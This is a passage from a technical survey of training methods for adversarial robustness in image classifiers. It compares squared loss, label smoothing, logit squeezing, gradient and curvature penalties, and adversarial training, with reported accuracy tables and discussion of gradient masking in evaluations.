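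The PGD results in the table avoid this problem because the researchers converted the outputs into class probabilities, applied a softmax and raised the cross-entropy. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of attacking squared loss directly may help the defender. That seems wrong, because an attacker can differentiate any function of the outputs.

The best evidence for squared loss comes from adversarial training. These are results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255:

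| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy, cross-entropy | Clean accuracy, squared loss | AutoAttack, cross-entropy | AutoAttack, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.9% | 87.3% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| 7 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 41.9% | 44.8% |

The gain of about three points is larger than the sampling error on 10,000 images, and a difference in clean accuracy can't explain it because clean accuracy is nearly equal. However, the squared-loss networks were also trained against a different attack, which changes the angle between the output and the correct target, so either the loss or the training attack could have produced the gain. Hu and colleagues also don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs for this comparison.

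Testing with random noise doesn't depend on gradients. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 70.2% when trained with squared loss and 69.7% with cross-entropy. The Wide ResNet's accuracies were 60.9% and 56.6%, but its clean accuracy was also 1.1 points higher with squared loss.

### The argument that cross-entropy leaves small margins

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, argue that cross-entropy puts the boundary too close to the data. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier on two separable classes. Gradient descent on cross-entropy never reaches a minimum, because larger weights always lower the loss, but the direction of the weights converges. The limiting direction gives the boundary that minimises ‖w‖² + b² among all boundaries that give every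 training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the largest margin, minimises only ‖w‖².

The difference appears with just two training points, (11, 1) in one class and (9, 1) in the other. The boundary with the largest margin is the vertical line x₁ = 10, at a distance of 1 from both points. It needs w = (1, 0) and b = −10 to give scores of 1 and −1, so ‖w‖² + b² is 101. The tilted boundary x₁ − 5x₂ − 5 = 0 gives the same scores, but its ‖w‖² + b² is only 1 + 25 + 25 = 51. Cross-entropy therefore converges to the tilted boundary, whose margin is 1/√26 ≈ 0.20. This boundary puts weight on x₂, which is constant in the training data but which an attacker can change.

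In general, if γ is the best possible margin, B is the bias and the training points all share the coordinates Δ_k along some set of perpendicular directions, the margin is at most

1/√(1/γ² + B² Σ_k Δ_k²).

The more directions in which the data don't vary, the more terms the sum can have. The effect also depends on where the origin is. In the example, subtracting 1 from both values of x₂ restores the full margin of 1.

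Nar and colleagues apply the theorem to the last internal layer of a neural network, whose outputs often vary in few directions. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 images of planes and horses, the layer's 84 features lay in a two-dimensional subspace after training with momentum. With two other training methods, 20 directions accounted for almost all the variance. The margin in the input also depends on how strongly the earlier layers amplify input changes, so a small margin in these features doesn't determine the input margin by itself.

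Differential training, an alternative to cross-entropy, uses the difference in score between an image x from one class and an image x′ from the other. With φ as the feature vector, the loss for each pair is (w·φ(x) − w·φ(x′) − 1)². The network trained with this loss reached 94.7% accuracy on unaltered test images, compared with 93.7% for cross-entropy, and kept much higher accuracy under PGD and CW attacks.

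This is weak support for the theory. The logistic version of the pair loss, which provably gives the largest margin for linear classifiers, did not produce a large margin in a neural network's input space. Only the squared version did, so squaring may matter more than pairing. The test used two classes, and its attacks were similar to those that overstated the robustness of other squared-loss networks. Nar and colleagues also expect other well-known losses to leave small margins, so their argument isn't specific to cross-entropy.

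The max-Mahalanobis centre loss from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also removes the softmax from training. It assigns each class a fixed centre in feature space and penalises the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, to pack each class's features densely around its centre. The centres are evenly spaced, so the loss closely resembles the one that Hu and colleagues tested, and an attack that simply maximises it has the same weakness. The result of a PGD attack that uses the training loss is therefore weak evidence of this network's robustness.

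### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Two methods that take less computation keep cross-entropy but discourage large logits. With K classes, label smoothing of strength α changes the correct class's target from 1 to 1 − α + α/K and the other targets from 0 to α/K. Logit squeezing, from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), adds a penalty on the norm of the logits. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that smoothing improved robustness to single-step, basic iterative, DeepFool and CW attacks on several datasets.

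Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, measured how label smoothing, logit squeezing and adversarial training change the logit margin and the L1 norm of its gradient. The margin divided by this norm is the first-order estimate of the max-norm distance to the decision boundary. On MNIST, adversarial training shrank both, but it shrank the gradient much more, so the estimated distance grew. Label smoothing alone also shrank both, but the smaller margin cancelled the benefit of the smaller gradient, and robustness fell slightly. The gradient norm by itself would have made the smoothed network look more robust than the ordinary one.

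Adding Gaussian noise to the training images changed this result. Label smoothing with noise produced a much smaller gradient and a larger estimated distance. Logit squeezing with noise even increased the margin while reducing the gradient. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best network trained with logit squeezing had 52.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 48.8% when PGD attacked the margin. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% and 46.9%, respectively.

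The ranking reversed when the attack used more steps. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked a similar squeezed network, its accuracy fell from 52.3% with 20 steps to 40.9% with 1,000. They acknowledge that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network under such strong attacks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had already found a much larger drop in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained networks with logit squeezing and Gaussian noise, then tuned PGD's step size, number of steps and number of random restarts. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, with a max-norm budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10.

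| Dataset and training | Default PGD | More and larger steps | The same with many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The strongest attack used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Plots of the loss around an image showed many local maxima, where a single PGD run can get stuck. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that its gradient-free attack was competitive with PGD at these numbers of restarts. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared more robust than adversarial training under the default PGD attack, but less robust under the strongest attack.

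Label smoothing without noise fails in a similar way. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9. The targets are then 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each wrong one, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by log(0.19/0.09) ≈ 0.75. These are the accuracies at 8/255, next to those of an adversarially trained network:

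| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD on the margin, 20 steps | 74.1% | 50.7% |
| PGD on each wrong class in turn | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Adaptive PGD | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD from varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% |

PGD was less successful with 20 smaller steps than with ten larger ones, an early sign that it was getting stuck. PGD on the margin did no better, so the cross-entropy gradient isn't the main cause. Varying the starting point helped most. An attack that restarts 20 times from points chosen to give very different logits fooled the network on almost every image.

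Adversarial training doesn't prevent this masking. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), a network trained on adversarial examples with heavy label smoothing looks more robust under PGD than it is. The paper also notes that several leading adversarial training methods use strong smoothing, so their PGD results need checking with other attacks.

Mild regularisation may still help adversarial training. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested logit regularisation against targeted and untargeted adaptive PGD attacks with five restarts. The methods weren't robust enough on their own, but some improved on the baseline when combined with adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues found a small gain with label smoothing, which is consistent with this result.

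### Convex losses and adversarial error

Training with any of these losses is a substitute for minimising the adversarial error directly, which is much harder. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, ask when minimising a substitute loss also minimises the adversarial error. They consider two classes and linear scores f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖₂ = 1. The adversarial 0–1 loss is 1 if an attacker can cause an error by moving x a Euclidean distance of at most γ, which is possible exactly when yf(x) ≤ γ.

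A substitute loss is calibrated if, at every input, nearly minimizing its expected value also nearly minimizes the expected adversarial loss. Bao and colleagues prove that no convex function of yf(x) is calibrated for linear models.

The problem arises at inputs where both labels are about equally likely. The expected value of a loss ℓ at a score s is then ½ℓ(s) + ½ℓ(−s). If ℓ is convex, this is at least ℓ(0), so a score of 0 minimizes the expected substitute loss. But a score of 0 puts the input on the boundary, where an attacker can cause an error whichever label is correct, so the expected adversarial loss is 1. Any score larger than γ in absolute value would reduce it to ½, because only one of the two labels would then count as an error.

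The theorem applies equally to logistic, exponential, hinge and squared loss on raw scores, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them over the others. Squared error on softmax outputs isn't convex in the score, but its expected value at such an input is also lowest at a probability of ½, so this loss fails in the same way.

Some non-convex losses are calibrated, including a shifted ramp loss, which stops increasing once an error is large enough. In a two-dimensional example, training with a ramp loss left 1.2% of the points within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 10.4% for a convex hinge loss.

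The theorem matters little for datasets with clear labels. Bao and colleagues also prove that convex losses can be calibrated if the probability of each label differs from ½ by at least some fixed amount, which is called Massart's noise condition. Most CIFAR-10 images probably satisfy it. The negative result also covers only linear models, and calibration doesn't always guarantee that training finds the best classifier within such a restricted class.

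### Linear and distance-based classifier heads

A network's final layer, or head, usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) compares this linear head with one that predicts the class whose centre is nearest to the feature vector. Under adaptive PGD with a small budget on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 kept high accuracy with the distance-based head, while the linear version's accuracy collapsed.

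Wang explains the difference by the relative change in a single score. A linear score w·z can be close to zero when the feature vector z is nearly perpendicular to w, so a small change in z can multiply it many times over. A distance is rarely close to zero, so its relative change is smaller. But a prediction depends on differences between scores, and for those the two heads are closely related. The squared distance to centre c_k is

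‖z − c_k‖² = ‖z‖² − 2c_k·z + ‖c_k‖².

The first term is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest centre gives the same prediction as a linear head with weights 2c_k and biases −‖c_k‖². The distance rule therefore can't be more robust than this linear head when the features and centres are fixed. Any real difference in robustness has to come from the features or centres that the network learns, although the attack can make the two seem to differ.

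Fitting the distance rule alone to an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network raised accuracy under adaptive PGD by 4.6 points, but fitting it to an adversarially trained ImageNet network lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1%.

Wang's final method is a hybrid whose centres combine averages from training with averages over the current batch of images, which the linear head first sorts into classes. The hybrid raised robust accuracy in every comparison, by 0.4 to 5.6 points, and reached 60.6% on the same ImageNet network. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

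These gains are hard to verify because a small input change can make the linear head classify an image differently, which suddenly moves the centres. Wang acknowledges that this obscures the gradient. The evaluation therefore computes perturbations on two substitutes, the linear head and a smoother version of the hybrid, and tests them on the hybrid. It also runs Square Attack directly on the hybrid. An attacker can use the gradient of the original linear-head network, but the best perturbation against a substitute may not be the best against the hybrid. A stronger attack on the hybrid could reduce or remove a gain of a few points.

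## Lowering the gradient and the curvature during training

Robust networks tend to have small gradients and little curvature, but adversarial training also changes many other properties of a network, so the correlation doesn't show that small values cause robustness. A more direct test is to add the gradient norm or a measure of curvature to the training loss as a penalty, train on unaltered images and then attack the network. If robust accuracy rises under strong attacks, lowering the measure probably helped. A rise only under weak attacks suggests gradient masking.

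### Double backpropagation

Drucker and LeCun introduced the gradient penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, and gradient descent needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. Their method, which they called double backpropagation, therefore runs backpropagation twice, first to compute g and then through that whole calculation to find how each weight affects g.

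Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea as a defence. They replaced the original squared-error loss with cross-entropy and minimised the average of

L(x) + λ‖g‖₂²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters, and attacked them mainly with single gradient steps. The penalised networks resisted perturbations computed on other networks well. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to 0.3, the budget it had trained with, and the penalty generally did better above that.

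The penalised network was vulnerable to single-step attacks computed on the network itself. Those perturbations also fooled all the other networks, so the penalised network's gradients still contained useful information and the penalty had not simply masked them. But single-step attacks can't show how much robustness the penalty added.

### The link to adversarial training

For a small budget ε, an attacker can raise the loss to at most about L(x) + ε‖g‖_*, where ‖g‖_* is the dual norm of the input gradient. Minimising this expression is equivalent to adversarial training when the loss is linear within the budget.

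Finlay and Oberman derive a squared norm by replacing the fixed budget with a cost. The attacker may use a perturbation v of any size but pays ‖v‖²/(2δ), where δ is a constant. If the curvature is at most C everywhere, a perturbation of length r gains the attacker at most

r‖g‖_* + ½Cr² − r²/(2δ).

This is largest at r = δ‖g‖_*/(1 − δC). Substituting that value gives an upper bound on the attacker's objective:

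L(x) + (λ/2)‖g‖_*², with λ = δ/(1 − δC).

The bound holds only if δ is below 1/C. In the ordinary CIFAR-100 network that Srinivas and colleagues measured, the average curvature was 6,062, so δ would have to be below 0.00017. The bound is therefore useful only for networks trained to have lower curvature.

Double backpropagation is slow on large networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate the squared norm from two values of the loss:

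‖g‖₂² ≈ [(L(x + hd) − L(x))/h]².

Here d is the unit vector along g, and training treats it as a constant. The estimate needs only two ordinary backward passes, and on CIFAR-10 it made training about 50% faster than double backpropagation. Because h is finite, the penalty also includes some of the loss's deviation from a straight line. The version for max-norm attacks uses d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input components. This gives ‖g‖₁²/N, so λ values are not comparable between the two versions unless one multiplies this penalty by N.

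They trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and two attacks that can succeed when gradients are masked. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| Training | Clean | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
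| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The rise from 1.1% to 41.3% is good evidence that reducing the gradient norm makes a network more robust. Finlay and Oberman report that adversarial training is about five points ahead, but at 8/255 this is true only of the network trained at 2/255. The network trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points ahead, although its clean accuracy is lower. At 2/255, the network trained with the stronger penalty is within sampling error of the best result, as we would expect from a first-order approximation.

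The method did less well on ImageNet, where training used the Euclidean version. At 2/255, the share of images with the correct class among the network's top five rose from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, it rose only from 1.1% to 4.1%.

### ImageNet and smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came much closer to adversarial training on ImageNet with a Swin-B transformer and an L1 penalty:

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)‖g‖₁.

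The budget ε is 4/255, and the pipeline divides the pixel values by a standard deviation of σ = 0.225. The factor ε/σ converts the budget to the units of g, so the penalty is 1.2 times the predicted first-order rise in loss. Dividing the whole objective by 0.8 makes the penalty 1.5 times that rise, which is how much a linear loss would rise under a budget of 6/255.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
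|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training, three PGD steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gap grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255. It may be narrow at small budgets partly because the comparison network was trained only at 4/255. A stronger penalty, with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

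As the section on robustness to attacks showed, the two robust networks in this table have nearly the same average gradient norm and curvature. The penalty achieved the intended gradient norm, so the remaining gap in robust accuracy must come from something these averages don't measure. One difference is that the penalised network, unlike the adversarially trained one, has small gradient norms on many images that it misclassifies even without an attack. A flatter loss can't raise robust accuracy on those images.

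The activation function affected training with the penalty far more than it affected adversarial training. The researchers replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which are smooth functions of similar shape. After three epochs of fine-tuning, they trained each version with both methods.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
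|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

A ReLU network's input gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. A tiny change in the weights almost never switches a unit for a given image, so the derivative of the penalty doesn't account for these jumps, and training can change the weights in a poor direction. But smoothness isn't always necessary, since Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU and still became more robust. The optimiser and the strength of the penalty probably matter too. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that training collapsed even with smooth activations if they used a non-adaptive optimiser or too high an initial learning rate.

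They also trained a network without penalizing the gradient's size, and instead aligned the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges in the image. It had 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.8% on clean images. Its gradient norm may have fallen as a side effect, but the result suggests that the gradient's direction also matters.

### Penalising changes in the gradient

CURE, the curvature regularisation method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, targets tr(H²) and not the trace. Estimating tr(H²) accurately from random products Hz at every training step would take many vectors. Since only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient points partly along the top eigenvector, the researchers use a single direction, z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂, and penalise

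‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂².

They fine-tuned ordinary networks for 20 epochs with this penalty and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test | Ordinary | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
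| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and its accuracy under the gradient-free SPSA attack was 44.5%. These results make severe gradient masking unlikely. The tests didn't include AutoAttack, which typically finds more adversarial examples than PGD even in adversarially trained networks, so the true accuracies are probably a few points lower.

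‖H‖_F, which covers all directions, also fell during fine-tuning while robust accuracy rose, so the penalty along one direction did not simply move the curvature elsewhere. With h = 1.5 on the 0–255 scale, the step moves each pixel by only 0.027, while the attack can move each pixel by up to 8. Smoothing the loss very close to the image evidently also changed it much further away.

On images of house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 12/255, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. The researchers suggest that CURE falls short of adversarial training because of higher-order effects or poorly tuned settings.

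### How the penalties relate in ReLU networks

CURE's penalty probably reduces both the gradient and the curvature, so CURE doesn't show whether curvature matters separately. In *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020) derive the exact relationship between the two for a two-class ReLU network with cross-entropy. If p is the probability of the correct class and ν is the length of the difference between the two logit gradients, the squared gradient norm is (1 − p)²ν² and the top eigenvalue of H is p(1 − p)ν². Penalizing either quantity therefore favors a smaller ν, which is the slope of the margin.

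The cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko, which is ν²/2 in this case, limits the slope and does not depend on p. A penalty on the Jacobian, ‖J‖_F², has almost the same effect. Guo and colleagues prove that the two have the same minimum if training adjusts only the last layer. Adding the same vector to both logit gradients leaves the loss unchanged, so the Jacobian penalty makes the two gradients equal and opposite, and then ‖J‖_F² = ν²/2.

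The logistic example shows why the factor p matters. Multiplying its logits by 10 leaves the decision boundary where it was.

| Penalty | Formula | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | (1 − p)²ν² | 1.81 | 0.000005 |
| Top eigenvalue | p(1 − p)ν² | 4.92 | 0.11 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | ν²/2 | 12.5 | 1,250 |

Training can therefore almost eliminate the gradient and curvature penalties on correctly classified images by making the network overconfident. The cross-Lipschitz and Jacobian penalties prevent this because larger logits increase them. A network trained with a gradient or curvature penalty needs the logit-scaling checks from the section on masking.

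The two derivative penalties also differ in which images they affect most. For a fixed ν, the gradient penalty changes fastest with p near the boundary, while the curvature penalty changes fastest for confident predictions. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two small networks to tell handwritten 7s from 1s and attacked them with four methods, averaging the results over ten runs. The cross-Lipschitz and Jacobian penalties gave similar robustness, and the curvature penalty did best at reasonably high strengths. This ranking may not hold for larger problems, because the task is easy and the comparison of curvature penalties doesn't extend to more than two classes.

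### Local linearity and second-order penalties

Local linearity regularisation searches all perturbations within the budget for the one at which the loss deviates most from its linear approximation, and penalises that deviation. This search uses PGD steps, but fewer than full adversarial training.

The second-order adversarial regulariser, SOAR, instead uses derivatives at the image and penalises an upper bound on how much a quadratic approximation of the loss can rise. If the perturbation has Euclidean norm at most ε and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue ν₁ is positive, the simplest bound of this kind is ε‖g‖₂ + ½ε²ν₁.

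Including the second-order term doesn't prevent masking. At the logistic point with its logits multiplied by 10, this bound is 0.004 for a budget of 0.25, but an attack of that size crosses the boundary and raises the loss by 2.58. Any reported gain from such a penalty therefore needs testing with attacks that don't rely on the loss gradient at the image.

ELLE-A, a newer local linearity method that needs less computation, adds its penalty to single-step adversarial training. In a retest by You and Lee on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255, it had 47.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 43.5% under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which trains on single-step attacks from noisy starting points without such a penalty, reached 45.2% under AutoAttack in about 60% of ELLE-A's training time.

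They also tested a gradient-alignment penalty, which is higher when the gradient points in different directions at an image and at a random point nearby. It reached 45.8% but took 3.02 hours, while ordinary ten-step adversarial training reached 48.3% in 2.34 hours.

### Training on noisy images

Training on images with added Gaussian noise penalises the Hessian trace without computing it, because the average loss on noisy copies of x is about L(x) + (σ²/2) tr H, by the noise formula.

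The penalty that noise training adds is weak against an attacker. If labels occur with the predicted probabilities, tr H and ‖g‖₂² have the same average by the Fisher identity, so noise training resembles Finlay and Oberman's Euclidean penalty with λ = σ². On a 0–1 pixel scale, noise with σ = 0.1 is clearly visible, but λ is then only 0.01, a tenth of the weakest penalty they tested. Matching λ = 1 would take σ = 1, the entire pixel range, which would hide the image and make the quadratic approximation useless.

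The noise also rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. With σ = 0.1, it typically moves the image by only 0.1 along the gradient, so few of the training perturbations resemble an attack.

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, connect noise training to tr(H²). Let η be the probability that noise moves the features entering the last layer by at most r. If w is the length of the longest class weight vector and all logits lie between −K and K, they prove that, in the quadratic approximation,

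tr(H²) ≤ (8/σ⁴)[ηw²r² + 4(1 − η)K²].

We can derive this from the mean squared change in the loss under noise. The formula for that mean, given in the section on combined estimates, includes the term (σ⁴/2) tr(H²). The other terms can't be negative, so tr(H²) is at most 2/σ⁴ times the mean squared change. When the features move by at most r, the loss changes by at most 2wr, and otherwise it changes by at most 4K.

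Stable features therefore force the curvature to be small, but the bound can be loose. With σ = 0.1, w = r = 1, K = 10 and η = 0.99, it allows the Hessian's Frobenius norm to be as large as 632. The 1% of draws that move the features further account for 80% of the bound on tr(H²). The result in the other direction contains a gradient term, so even a loss with no curvature can change under noise if its slope is large.

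Nguyen and colleagues train on noisy images, but they also pull the features of clean and noisy images towards the centre of their class and push the centres away from the decision boundaries. They do this partly because training on noisy images alone often lowers accuracy on clean ones. They report substantial gains on images with random occlusions or reduced resolution. These corruptions aren't chosen to fool the network, so the gains are more consistent with protection against noise than against attacks.

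### Bounding the adversarial loss

The quadratic upper bound of You and Lee keeps the attack but changes the loss that training minimises. Let z be the logits of the original image and z′ those of the attacked one. The curvature of cross-entropy in the logits never exceeds ½, so the loss on the attacked image is at most

L(x) + (p − y)·(z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂²,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities for the original image and y is the vector with a 1 for the true class. At the logistic point, if we write the score as the difference between logits of ½ and −½, a step of 0.20 to the boundary gives a bound of 0.707. The true loss there is 0.693.

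Minimising the bound raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM and from 48.3% to 49.9% for ten-step PGD training. The top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, was also generally smaller. But the bound directly penalises changes in the logits under attack, so the lower curvature may be a result of the added robustness, not its cause.

With FGSM-RS, another single-step method, robust accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee attribute the drop to poor adversarial examples. If the training attack misses the vulnerable directions, smoothing the loss along the directions it finds gives little protection.

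### Changing the activation's curvature

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* varies the activation function instead of the loss. The families it tests include softplus, (1/α)log(1 + e^(αt)), whose second derivative peaks at α/4, and Swish, t/(1 + e^(−αt)), whose second derivative peaks at α/2. Both approach ReLU as α grows.

For the same α, networks from different families had different robust accuracies under AutoAttack. Their accuracies were nearly equal when they had the same peak second derivative and that peak was below 15. Robust accuracy was highest for peaks between 4 and 10 with three adversarial training methods, two architectures and two datasets. The experiments used one training run per setting, so small differences within that range may be noise.

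The second derivatives of GELU and SiLU peak at about 0.8 and 0.5, well below the best range. A smaller peak is therefore not always better, even though the activation's second derivative contributes to the input Hessian. The best range probably also depends on batch normalisation, which fixes the typical size of the activation's input.

The paper explains the optimum using the weight Hessian, whose diagonal entries had their smallest root mean square in the same range. This doesn't show whether the input curvature was also lowest there.

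### Training without input gradients

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) finds sensitive directions without differentiating with respect to the input. If the vector t entering a ReLU layer has at least one negative entry, the layer outputs t minus its component along the unit vector v in the direction of t − |t|. For example, if t = (3, −4), then v = (0, −1), and removing that component leaves (3, 0). Multiplying each hidden layer's v by the transposed weight matrices of that layer and all earlier ones gives one direction in input space per layer. The calculation resembles a backward pass through the network with its ReLUs removed.

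Training penalises the network's response along these directions. On handwritten digits, removing them from adversarial perturbations lowered the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.4%.

The penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Networks trained with it match those from three-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and those from 40-step training for up to 1.2%. A handwritten digit has a length of about 9, so 2% is about 0.18. The usual max-norm budget of 0.3 for these images allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4. The method therefore works only in a small neighbourhood of the image, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that it transfers to larger images.

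### Fine-tuning vision-language models

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a method called GRACE. GRACE trains with small adversarial changes to the weights, which flattens the loss in weight space. It also keeps the features of clean and attacked images close together.

On ImageNet, GRACE had 22.4% accuracy under PGD attacks of size 4/255, while WiSE-FT, a fine-tuning method that stays close to the original weights, had 0%. The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian with respect to the weights was about half as large for GRACE as for WiSE-FT. It was also about half as large for TeCoA, which trains on attacked images. GRACE's feature penalty uses attacked images too, so its gain may come from those images. The study doesn't test whether reducing input curvature would have the same effect.

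### Computation and robust accuracy

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass. Three-step adversarial training therefore takes eight passes per batch, six for the attack and two to update the weights, while ordinary training takes two. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five for their gradient penalty. CURE needs two backward passes for its penalty, compared with about ten for a strong attack. It ran for only 20 epochs, on networks that had already completed ordinary training.

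Training times depend on the hardware and the code, so this table gives each as a multiple of the time for ordinary training in the same study. Robust accuracy is for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and only the last three rows use AutoAttack.

| Method and dataset | Relative time | Robust accuracy | Relative time, multi-step adversarial training | Its robust accuracy |
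|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and Oberman, gradient penalty, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 41.3% | 5.9 | 54.0% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, gradient penalty, ImageNet | 2.5 | 51.6% | 3.9 | 56.1% |
| You and Lee, ELLE-A, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 43.5% | 4.1 | 48.3% |
| You and Lee, N-FGSM with the upper bound, CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 47.0% | 4.1 | 48.3% |

Gradient penalties take between a third and three fifths less time than multi-step adversarial training, but their robust accuracy is 4.5 to 12.7 points lower. Single-step adversarial training now offers a better trade-off between training time and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Single-step training with the upper bound comes within 1.3 points of ten-step training and takes less than a third of the time.

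The best adversarially trained networks are much more robust than networks trained with a penalty. The leading CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison reaches a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, while networks trained with penalties that use only unaltered images reach about 41% under weaker tests. Larger networks and more training data probably account for part of that gap. On ImageNet, a Swin-L adversarially trained with a 2023 recipe reaches 59.6% at 4/255, eight percentage points more than the smaller Swin-B trained with a gradient penalty.
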